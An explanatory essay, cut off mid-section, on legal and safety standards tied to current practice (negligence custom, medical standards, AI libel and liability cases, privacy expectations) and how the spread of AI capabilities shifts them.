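# Legal and safety standards tied to current practice, and how they drift as AI capabilities spread

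## Rules that measure conduct against current practice

Some laws and safety standards set a fixed limit, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Others measure conduct against what people currently do. A duty to drive as careful drivers do gives no number, so the driver, and later perhaps a court, has to work out the permitted speed from how careful people drive on that road in that weather. Much of the law works in this second way. Doctors owe their patients the skill that competent doctors ordinarily show, and merchants' contracts take on the meanings customary in their trade. Since 2023, AI companies have also published safety policies, parts of which depend on what other AI systems can already do.

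The difference matters because practice changes. The law professor Gibson (2008) observes in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* that if everyone starts driving at seventy, a speed limit of fifty-five remains fifty-five, at least on paper. The duty to drive as careful drivers do may by then permit a higher speed, even though no legislature has changed it.

A rule's *anchor* is whatever the rule refers to in order to set how much it requires. A *fixed anchor* is a date, a number or an outcome, and it stays the same until someone amends it. A *moving anchor* changes level as practice or technology changes, with no amendment of the rule. *Drift* is the resulting change in what the rule requires. Changing a fixed anchor takes a decision. When a legislature raises a speed limit, for example, someone proposes the change, others vote on it, and the new limit has a starting date. Drift happens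 without such a decision, and it can go a long way before anyone notices.

The legal distinction between rules and standards is older than the distinction between fixed and moving anchors, and not quite the same. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and courts give a standard its content afterwards. *How to Do Things with Standards* distinguishes them by wording, with rules using precise, descriptive terms and standards using terms that call for judgment. Gibson imagines a speed limit that continually resets to the average speed of the cars that passed in the last 24 hours. This limit is precise enough to post on a sign, but its anchor moves. Conversely, a duty to be as careful as a reasonable driver was in 2023 is vague but has a fixed anchor.

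How much a rule drifts when practice changes depends on how closely it follows practice. Gibson separates rules that defer to practice from rules that merely refer to it. The self-adjusting limit defers completely. A duty to drive at a "safe" speed only refers to practice. A court would look at what most drivers do, but also at studies of speed and accidents, which slow the drift.

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Simons's *Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law* describes negligence as the unreasonable creation of a risk of harm. Courts judge what is reasonable partly by what people in the defendant's position ordinarily do. According to Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, following custom is evidence of due care in most American cases, but in medicine the profession's custom sets the standard.

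### Four anchors that move

Moving anchors fall into four groups. In the table, the contract and trademark examples are Gibson's, and the boiler and the workshop are hypothetical.

| What the rule refers to | Neutral example | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| What firms do (industry custom) | A court reads an unclear contract term as merchants in that trade use it | Merchants start to use the term differently |
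| What people expect | One brand name infringes another if ordinary shoppers, taking ordinary care, would confuse them | Shoppers grow used to telling similar names apart |
| What is known or achievable (state of the art) | A contract calls for the most efficient boiler on sale at the delivery date | A manufacturer brings out a better boiler |
| What risk already exists | A town admits a new workshop if it adds little to the street's background noise | The street gets louder |

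Lawyers use "state of the art" to mean accepted practice, the best practice available or the most advanced knowledge. Knowledge usually advances first and accepted practice last, sometimes many years later.

Some AI safety frameworks contain a rule that closely resembles the noise rule. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. For instance, a company might hold back a model that could give real help with a biological weapon until it has protections against theft and misuse. Some frameworks count only *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds compared with a stated baseline, so the safeguards they require can depend heavily on whether the baseline moves.

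### How an anchor moves

The most obvious cause of drift is a change in practice. When cars get better brakes, careful drivers go faster, so a duty to drive as they do permits higher speeds than before.

An anchor can also move before anyone's conduct changes. As soon as a manufacturer puts a better boiler on sale, the contract in the table requires that boiler, even if nobody has bought one. Existing risk, used as an anchor, can move in much the same way. Once anyone can get a dangerous ability from a free source, a new product with the same ability adds little risk, so a rule that counts only added risk will allow it.

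Sometimes a rule changes the practice it is tied to. Gibson gives the example of a doctor who examines a swollen lymph node and is nearly sure that it is only infected. She orders an ultrasound anyway, because a jury might later disagree. If enough of her colleagues do the same, the ultrasound becomes common practice, and because common practice defines reasonable care, leaving it out becomes negligent. A doctor who wants a margin of safety must then order a biopsy as well. Gibson calls this doctrinal feedback. The noise rule works the same way. Each workshop that passes the test raises the background noise against which the town tests the next one, until the town allows a workshop that it would have refused at the start.

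Feedback can raise or lower a standard, as the self-adjusting speed limit shows. Suppose the limit starts at 55 and everyone drives 2% above it. The next day's limit is 55 × 1.02, the day after that 55 × 1.02², and after twelve days it is about 70. If everyone drives 2% below the limit instead, it falls to about 43 over the same twelve days. In both cases, every driver stays within 2% of the posted speed.

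Gibson draws on earlier work by John Calfee and Richard Craswell to argue that when a rule's wording or enforcement is uncertain, whether people do more or less than it requires depends on their incentives. They do less if cutting corners is profitable and they will probably escape liability. They do more if extra care costs little and they might have to pay damages even if they comply. Gibson places most doctors in the second group. He notes that if this loop were all there was to negligence law, people would end up taking extreme precautions, but courts usually consider more than custom.

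One technical advance can push two rules in opposite directions. Suppose cheap AI tools for finding security flaws in software become common. Firms that check their code with these tools raise the customary standard a court will apply to a firm that did not, so the duty of care tightens. But attackers also get the tools, which raises the existing risk of attack, so a rule that counts only the risk added to that baseline loosens.

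### How fast AI capabilities spread

*Capability diffusion* is the spread of an ability from a few leading AI systems to many cheap or freely available ones. It happens mainly through *open-weight models*, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. Closed models run on machines the developer controls, so the developer can monitor customers, ban them or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, since users can strip out the safeguards and pass copies on. An anchor that depends on what is freely available can therefore move up but hardly back down.

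Several groups have tried to measure how long AI capabilities take to spread. The most recent figure comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which compares models on the Progress Index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis's common scale for systems released in different years. For each major open release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when the open model's weights became public. The best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Its weights came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

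The lag measured this way grows by a day each day until a strong open model arrives, then drops. It is measured back from the open model's score, so it doesn't predict when open models will match Claude Fable 5.2, which led on December 3 with a score of 368. Raschka adds that the companies may have reached the earlier scores sooner with private models, which would make the real delay longer. His figures for past releases, 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, show no steady trend.

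In cybersecurity the delay is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry and Jaeho Lee for the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The estimate uses a security version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That is between the scores of two closed OpenAI models released six to seven months before October, GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). The best closed models had since reached 171.

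Two or three points is a small difference to use for dating a model. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. In data that Epoch AI published in May for its general index, GPT-5.4's uncertainty range was about 153 to 164, which includes GPT-5.5's central score of 158. The method probably can't support an estimate more precise than "roughly half a year".

A separate set of tests suggests a similar delay. In mid-2026 AISI tested open and closed models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the networks it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI's internal tests of open models from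 January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

A model can be only a few months behind another and still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in AISI's records only that April.

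Findings collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from after the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If so, public scores overstate the ability of open models, and capabilities spread somewhat more slowly than the headline figures suggest.

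An AI ability spreads further once its price falls. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 a task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later that performed comparably on the short tasks, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The saving in the other pair was much smaller, from $15.17 to $6.12. All these figures use advertised prices. The discount is smaller still among the most capable models. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the best open model is three index points behind the best closed one, at 60% of the price. Hardware also limits who can use these models, but less than it used to. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the leading systems of a year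 earlier or less.

Capabilities also spread through imitation. Once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others know where to put their effort, and they can train on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. *Kimi K3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, described the July 2026 model of that name as the result of scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments. It estimated that the gap, previously debated as being six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

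In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that an openly released model could do this too. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of the company that released the open model, but Epoch AI's security scores for the two models, 165 and 160, broadly agree with their finding.

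Firms don't necessarily start using a model as soon as it becomes available. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Augusto Marietti, the chief executive of the software company Kong, reported a surge in the use of open-weight models over the previous quarter because the flagship models cost too much. That is one executive's impression, and firms still have to choose a tool, test it and change their routines around it. A rule based on what firms do changes only as they do that work, while a rule based on existing risk can change on the day the weights become public.

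## Industry custom in negligence law, from the tugboats of 1932 to AI developers

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, headed north from Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. A gale caught them off New Jersey on March 9. The last barge in each line sprang a leak, its pumps failed, and it sank the next day after the crew had got off. The owners of the coal sued the owner of the lost barges, who blamed the tugs.

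The tugs had passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only shelter on that stretch of coast, at about midnight on March 8 in fair weather. Four other tugs with similar tows had stopped there some hours earlier. Three of their masters testified, and all had heard government weather reports by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but the sets belonged to the captains, and neither worked well enough to pick up the forecasts.

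No statute required tugs of this type to carry a receiver. In the 1931 trial ruling, *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, Judge Coxe reasoned that the standard of seaworthiness changes as ships' equipment changes, especially when a device has become regular equipment through common use. One master had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios. Coxe concluded that the practice was almost universal, so the owner should have supplied working sets. Because the barges were also unfit for sea, he split the loss of the barges between the two companies.

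The owner of the tugs appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, and lost again, for a different reason. Writing for the court in *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) agreed that prudent masters who had heard the forecasts would have taken shelter, but he did not accept that the trade had a custom of carrying radios. Only one company equipped its tugs with them. The other sets were the captains' own property, "partly a toy, partly a part of the equipment".

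The owner could therefore argue that it was not careless to lack something that most of its competitors also lacked. Hand replied that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but "strictly it is never its measure", because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device. Courts have the last word, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A reliable radio cost little, a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges could not manoeuvre out of trouble, and radio was the only way to learn of some dangers in time. Hand also relied on the narrower ground that there was no custom of going without radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. The court could therefore say that those who carried them were right to do so.

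Retellings tend to leave out that last step. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, describe the custom in the case as one of not having radios. But the two judges read the same testimony differently. Coxe found that 90% of the tugs had radios and Hand found that only one company supplied them, largely because Coxe counted the captains' own sets and Hand did not. Anyone trying to establish what is customary with AI will face the same difficulty. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that staff in most organisations now use AI agents without the organisation's approval. That might already be a custom by Coxe's way of counting, though probably not yet by Hand's.

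The disagreement affects how the rule drifts. If custom sets the standard, as it more or less did for Coxe, the duty to carry a radio begins once most tugs have one. Under Hand's approach, the duty can begin as soon as a good set is cheap, and the standard doesn't fall just because a whole trade has become careless.

### Weighing cost against risk

If custom does not settle whether someone was negligent, a court needs another test. Hand provided one in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about another barge, which broke loose in New York harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore. His test, known as the Hand formula, uses the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

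Suppose a working radio costs a tug owner $100 a year, and a tug without one has a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing barges and cargo worth $100,000 in a storm it could have avoided. The expected loss is $200 a year, so going without a radio is negligent, even if no other tug carries one. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, the expected loss is $50 and the owner may do without. If the cost of a radio then falls to $40 a year, going without becomes negligent again, although the risk has not changed. The standard set by the formula therefore also shifts over time, but with prices and knowledge instead of habits.

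*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain the tugboat ruling itself, comparing the price of a receiver with the value of the cargo. Hand mentioned the small cost of a receiver in 1932, but he did not do that calculation. Courts seldom do it even now, because they rarely have figures for P, the probability of harm. The formula is more useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the standard. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies it to how much human checking an AI system needs, where the burden is the time people spend checking.

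Section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out the modern American rule on custom. Following the custom of others in like circumstances is evidence of care, but a court can still find negligence. Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence but does not require that finding. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported cases about technology and found much the same pattern. Compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive, and breaking one was rarely enough by itself. Their sample is fairly small and leaves out cases that settled.

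*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) recounts an experiment that the legal scholar Kevin Tobia published in 2018. Tobia asked more than two hundred people about thirteen quantities, such as how many weeks late a building project might finish. The amount people thought reasonable generally fell between the amount they thought average and the amount they thought ideal. If jurors reason like this when they apply the instruction, a change in practice shifts their standard only part of the way, because the standard also depends on what they think ought to happen.

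### Why doctors largely set their own standard

Courts have given custom much more weight in medical cases. In England the leading case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam broke his hips during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without a muscle relaxant and without holding him down. Psychiatrists disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

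Under the *Bolam* test, a treatment stays lawful as long as one responsible group of doctors still uses it, even if that group is a minority. When medicine improves, the legal minimum therefore rises about as fast as the slowest respectable practitioners change what they do. The House of Lords qualified this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come to him, and the experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor who had come would have put a tube in his airway. The Lords held that a court need not accept expert opinion that has no logical basis, and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. They expected judges to reject a body of medical opinion only rarely, and the family lost.

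The best-known American attempt to go further is *Helling v. Carey*, decided by the Supreme Court of Washington State in 1974. Barbara Helling had seen the same ophthalmologists for years before she learned, at 32, that she had glaucoma, a disease in which pressure damages the optic nerve. By then she had lost most of her field of vision. A simple pressure test would have caught the disease earlier, but ophthalmologists did not routinely give it to patients under 40 because only about one in 25,000 of them has glaucoma. The court cited Hand's tugboat opinion, called the test cheap and harmless, and held the doctors negligent without leaving the question to a jury.

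It is less obvious that the court was right by Hand's own formula. At an assumed price of $4 a test, doctors would spend $100,000 for every case they found. A young woman's sight may well be worth that. But the test also raises false alarms, which bring healthy patients more appointments and worry, so the true burden is higher than the price. The court did no such calculation, and critics took the case as a warning about judges practising medicine.

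Washington's legislature reacted within a year, passing a 1975 statute that required patients to prove that the doctor lacked the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. This looked like a return to custom, but in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) the state's supreme court held that the rule in *Helling* survived, noting that legislators had dropped an earlier draft about the care that other doctors *practised*. Few states copied *Helling* directly, but deference to medical custom has weakened more quietly. The law professor Philip Peters counted a dozen states that, by 2000, had expressly refused to be bound by it.

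Courts defer to doctors partly because judges and jurors cannot easily assess medical treatment, and they cannot easily assess AI development either. But Hurwitz and Lu note that the professional standard mostly covers self-regulating professions, whose members need a licence and can lose it. Training a language model requires no licence. On that view, AI developers are closer to tug owners than to doctors, and their customs should count only as evidence of reasonable care.

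Others would make the legal standard depend on how far experts agree. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi considers whether people who build AI models should be held to a professional standard. He would hold them strictly liable at first, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. Later he would apply ordinary reasonable care where experts can settle on baseline practices, and customary care where the work still depends on contested judgment. Under customary care, a developer could defend almost any practice that a respectable part of the field shares. That might protect a lot of conduct in a field that changes its methods every few months.

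### A libel suit over a chatbot's mistake

A Georgia state trial court compared OpenAI with its industry in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel case it decided on May 19, 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group, and it invented a claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the group. Riehl suspected an error and confirmed it within 90 minutes, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

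The court rejected the claim on three independent grounds: the output did not communicate a defamatory fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had suffered no damage (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). The fault ground is closest to the tugboat case. In libel, negligence means falling short of the care that a reasonable publisher would take, given the skill and experience normal in the profession. Walters offered no evidence of what that care would be. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the court relied on testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company "leads the AI industry" in trying to reduce mistaken output.

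Walters also argued that it was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make things up. The court rejected this argument. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's reasoning that such a rule would make the company liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which would be strict liability. A plaintiff therefore has to show more than that the company knew its product sometimes fails, and must identify something the company should have done and didn't.

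The ruling on disclaimers depends instead on what people expect. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction, and he had seen repeated warnings, so the court decided that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. If that reasoning spreads, a chatbot company's libel risk will fall as the public becomes more sceptical of chatbots, and rise again if the systems become reliable enough for people to stop checking. Goldman remarks that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is little left to litigate. AEI (2025) welcomed the ruling because it rewards companies for warning users and working to reduce errors.

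Goldman also objects to the comparison with the industry because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets its own standard, which it will then always meet, while smaller companies may not. Under Hand's reasoning, even an industry leader can be negligent if it lags behind what is cheap and available, but someone has to present evidence that it does. Walters presented none and did not rebut OpenAI's expert. The case is therefore weak authority for treating industry leadership as a complete defence, especially as it is a single trial court's decision on facts unusually bad for the plaintiff.

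Stronger cases have followed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve product liability suits against OpenAI in February 2026. On November 16, 2026, the State of California filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*. According to Blycha and colleagues, the suit follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and claims that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. To decide whether the safeguards were inadequate, a court will probably have to ask what other developers do, and then whether that is good enough.

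### Do voluntary commitments make a custom?

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and many publish policies on testing and security. Kierans and colleagues argue that such voluntary standards already have legal force through negligence law. Because American courts ask what is reasonable, a document such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, can help show what a careful developer does, even though no law requires anyone to follow it. A company that skipped a test its competitors had all promised to run would then have to explain why.

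Treating these promises as a custom raises two problems. First, a custom is what firms do, and a promise is only evidence of that. If several companies promise a test and then quietly stop running it, a plaintiff who relies on the documents will describe a stricter custom than the one that exists. Second, Hurwitz and Lu argue that courts respect custom because it reflects what a trade has learned from its accidents. AI has not had decades of accidents, so its early standards reflect little of that learning, and they expect courts to use these standards as reference points for expert witnesses instead of letting them define the duty.

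A company's own policy is also a weak basis for a claim. Hurwitz and Lu describe a case in which a court treated a firm's internal standards as relevant to negligence but not decisive. When plaintiffs argue that a firm took on a legal duty by announcing a policy, courts usually want proof that somebody relied on the policy or that it made the danger worse. If internal policies counted heavily, the legally safest choice for a company would be to publish less ambitious ones.

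Insurers may turn promises into practice faster than courts do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers consider which standards a customer has passed an audit against, and that reinsurers encourage insurers to make some standards a condition of cover. Such a requirement can spread through an industry in one round of policy renewals. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk and so has a stake in the recommendation, but insurers have done this before, founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

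### Comparing an AI with everyone who does the task

Custom describes what firms do to prevent harm, but in *Reasonable AI* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes looking at how much harm results. He argues that comparing an AI system to a reasonable person sets the bar too low where machines should do better than people, and that there are often too few other AI systems to compare it to. Under his test, an AI is negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of thing.

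Suppose humans cause 10 harms per million tasks, and a new AI system that causes 6 per million takes over 10% of the tasks. The combined rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the share of tasks each performs. Here it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 harms per million.

| Share of tasks done by AI | Average if the AI causes 6 | Average if the AI causes 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 | 10.4 |
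| 50% | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 13.6 |

In every row, the better AI passes and the worse one fails, because an average of two numbers lies between them. Other companies' results can change from row to row. A second company competing with the better AI, whose own AI causes 8 harms per million and has a negligible share of the work, passes comfortably at first, reaches the limit when its rival has half the tasks, and fails after that. Diamantis wants this effect, in which the standard gets stricter as AI improves and spreads.

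The same mechanism loosens the standard if a worse system spreads, perhaps because it is much cheaper than human labour. A second AI that causes 12 harms would fail at the start. Once it does more than half the tasks, it passes because its level of harm has become normal, although it is more dangerous than the people it replaces.

Liability should slow this down, because the firm behind the worse AI must pay for the injuries it causes as it spreads. How much it does so depends on how many victims sue. Diamantis claims that the test leads firms to release "all and only" the algorithms that make people safer overall. That holds early on, when the average is close to the human rate. Later, whether it holds depends on what a new system replaces. The AI that causes 8 harms fails the test when the average is 6.4, yet it would still make each task it took over from a human safer.

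The result also depends on sorting tasks into the right groups. If an AI takes the easy jobs and leaves the hard ones to people, its rate looks good and theirs gets worse, even if nobody's skill has changed. A rate also doesn't capture differences between harms. A driver who hits a pedestrian in fog and one who hits a pedestrian in broad daylight each add one to the count, but most people would call only the second careless. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, would hold models to the standard the law already uses for human behaviour, which draws attention to the kind of mistake as well as the number.

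### How jurors treat doctors who use AI

A doctor may harm a patient by following an AI system's advice or by rejecting it. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that existing law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm their own decisions. They reasoned that doctors who give standard care are protected from liability, so departing from it on an AI system's advice adds legal risk and no legal benefit.

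*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a 2021 study by Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor received AI advice on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more leniently than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose received no similar leniency. Custom mattered to participants, but less than the *JAMA* argument assumed.

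Michael Bernstein and colleagues published a larger set of radiology comparisons in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They told 1,334 adults about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. In the brain bleed story, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved and 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, 73% sided with the patient. The cancer story followed the same pattern, with 65%, 64% and 79%. When participants in the brain bleed story were told how often the AI raised false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell to about half.

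Participants in both studies read a short text and answered alone. Real jurors listen to expert witnesses, argue with each other and follow a judge's instructions, and most malpractice claims settle before any jury hears them. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what lawyers on each side will expect than of how trials will end. The radiology results still give hospitals a reason not to buy the AI, since using it creates a record of every time a doctor overruled it. Fear of liability could keep AI out of hospitals for a while, and so keep it from becoming customary.

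Courts or lawyers might one day ask an AI what is reasonable. Patel and colleagues asked 26 language models and 500 people 25 questions of the kind Tobia had used, including how many data breaches a year are reasonable for a technology company. The models' answers generally fell within the range of the human answers, but they varied less and leaned more toward government and corporations. A standard based on chatbots' answers would probably be more uniform than a jury's and somewhat more favorable to companies.

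### When leaving AI out becomes negligent

X-rays went through the same loop as ultrasound in Gibson's example. Röntgen showed in 1895 that they could produce images of the body, and many doctors at first treated them as a curiosity. Hurwitz and Lu, drawing on the historian Tal Golan, describe how American courts began to admit X-ray pictures as evidence in 1897. Surgeons were soon advised to take them in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves. X-rays then became standard practice, partly because they were so useful in court.

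When a duty to use AI begins depends on which custom rule applies. In a state that defers to medical custom, a radiologist who reads scans without AI is safe from liability until most colleagues have stopped doing so. In England, under *Bolam*, the radiologist may be safe for longer still. Under Hand's approach the duty could start much earlier, once the evidence is good and the burden is low. The evidence for breast screening is fairly good. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists and cut the reading workload by 44%. A precaution that saves labour has a very small burden. But some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and the workload saving was measured against two readers, so it is weak evidence for clinics that have only ever used one.

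In negligence cases, courts judge conduct by what people knew and could do when they acted. A patient whose doctor missed a tumour in 2024 therefore cannot prove negligence just by pointing to the tools of 2026. Hurwitz and Lu report that judges are cautious about using a later standard to prove what an industry knew earlier, though they may still admit it to show that a safer design was feasible.

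### Patching software when attackers have AI

Software security shows how a custom can become unreasonable because the danger has changed. When a company such as Microsoft publishes a fix for a security flaw, attackers can use the fix to find the flaw, so customers need to install the fix before someone attacks them. They usually test it first, because a bad update can also do damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

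Customary patching deadlines date from a period when attackers were slower. The payment card industry's security standard gives firms a month to install critical patches, and a 2019 directive to US federal agencies allowed 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for serious ones. Organisations are slower in practice. Verizon found in its 2024 report on data breaches that they took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. The security firm Mandiant calculated that the average time before attackers exploited a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. Most of that fall came before AI could do much of the work. Since then, according to the Anthropic researchers quoted earlier, an openly released model has become able to build complete attack tools.

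Suppose installing a patch at once, with overtime and some downtime, costs a firm $30,000 more than waiting for the monthly update, and a break-in would cost $5 million. If the chance of a break-in through that flaw during the month is 0.2%, the expected loss from waiting is $10,000, and waiting is reasonable. If cheap AI tools raise the chance to 2%, the expected loss is $100,000, and the firm should patch immediately, even though nothing about the firm or its competitors has changed. AI can also lower the burden of patching, for instance by testing patches automatically, which would further favor a duty to patch immediately.

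A firm that follows the monthly custom could still show that other firms do the same, and under the Restatement the court would have to consider that evidence, though it would not be a complete defence. Plaintiffs would still need to prove that a faster patch would have stopped the attack, as the barge owner proved that a working radio would have brought the tugs into shelter. That argument would fail if the attacker used the flaw before a patch existed. The plaintiffs' best evidence on custom would probably come from firms that already patch within days, since Hand found it enough that some tugs had radios while others did not.

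## Reasonable expectations of privacy since 1967

A court can find out what an industry does by calling witnesses from it, as the judges in the tugboat cases did. Some legal standards refer instead to what people expect, which is harder to establish. Product safety law has one such standard, but American judges have argued about expectations most in the law on police searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant from a judge to search for evidence, and to get one they must show a fair probability of finding it. If their conduct does not count as a search, they need neither a warrant nor a reason.

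For much of the twentieth century, courts defined a search by property rights. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court decided that wiretapping was not a search because the agents had not trespassed. The modern definition comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a Los Angeles phone booth from which Charles Katz was passing betting information to Miami and Boston. An appeals court upheld his conviction because nobody had entered the booth. The Supreme Court reversed it, reasoning that a person who shuts the door and pays for a call may assume that nobody is broadcasting his words. The Court also cited the "vital role" of the public telephone in private communication, so the ruling already depended partly on how people used a technology.

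Later courts took their test from a separate opinion by Justice John Marshall Harlan. Under this test, police carry out a search if they intrude on something that a person actually expected to keep private and society is prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. The test does not protect conversations in the open, because people cannot reasonably expect that nobody will overhear them. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that the amendment covered only tangible things and that judges had no authority to rewrite it to bring it "into harmony with the times".

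### The circularity objection

Richard Posner, then a law professor, objected in 1979 that the test is circular because it bases legal protection on people's expectations, which themselves depend on what the law protects. In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Kugler and Strahilevitz traced this objection through decades of opinions and scholarship and found that nearly everyone accepted it. One form of this circularity arises when judges call an expectation reasonable only because earlier cases protected it. The Supreme Court tried to rule this out in *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978) by requiring expectations to have a source outside search law, such as property law or a shared social understanding.

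Basing privacy protection on the public's understanding works only if that understanding is independent of the law. If people get used to whatever the police do, a government could shrink the protection by introducing surveillance gradually and publicising each step. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court considered an extreme case in which the government announced on national television that officers would enter homes without warrants. The Court said that people might then stop expecting privacy at home, and courts would have to decide what people ought to be able to expect.

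Technology can wear down expectations of privacy even when no one intends it. People who live on a street full of doorbell cameras may come to assume that someone is filming them, and a judge may then find it unreasonable to assume otherwise. How far this goes depends on how judges read Harlan's test. Justice Neil Gorsuch complained in a separate opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court case about phone location records, that nobody knows whether the test concerns the expectations people have or the ones they should have. The standard shifts with people's habits under the first reading, but only when judges change their minds under the second.

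### Planes, helicopters and thermal imagers

In 1982 police in Santa Clara, California, heard that Dante Ciraolo was growing marijuana behind his house. Two high fences blocked the view, so officers flew over in a private plane and photographed the plants from 1,000 feet. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) that this was not a search, because planes routinely flew over the yard and any passenger who looked down could have seen the plants.

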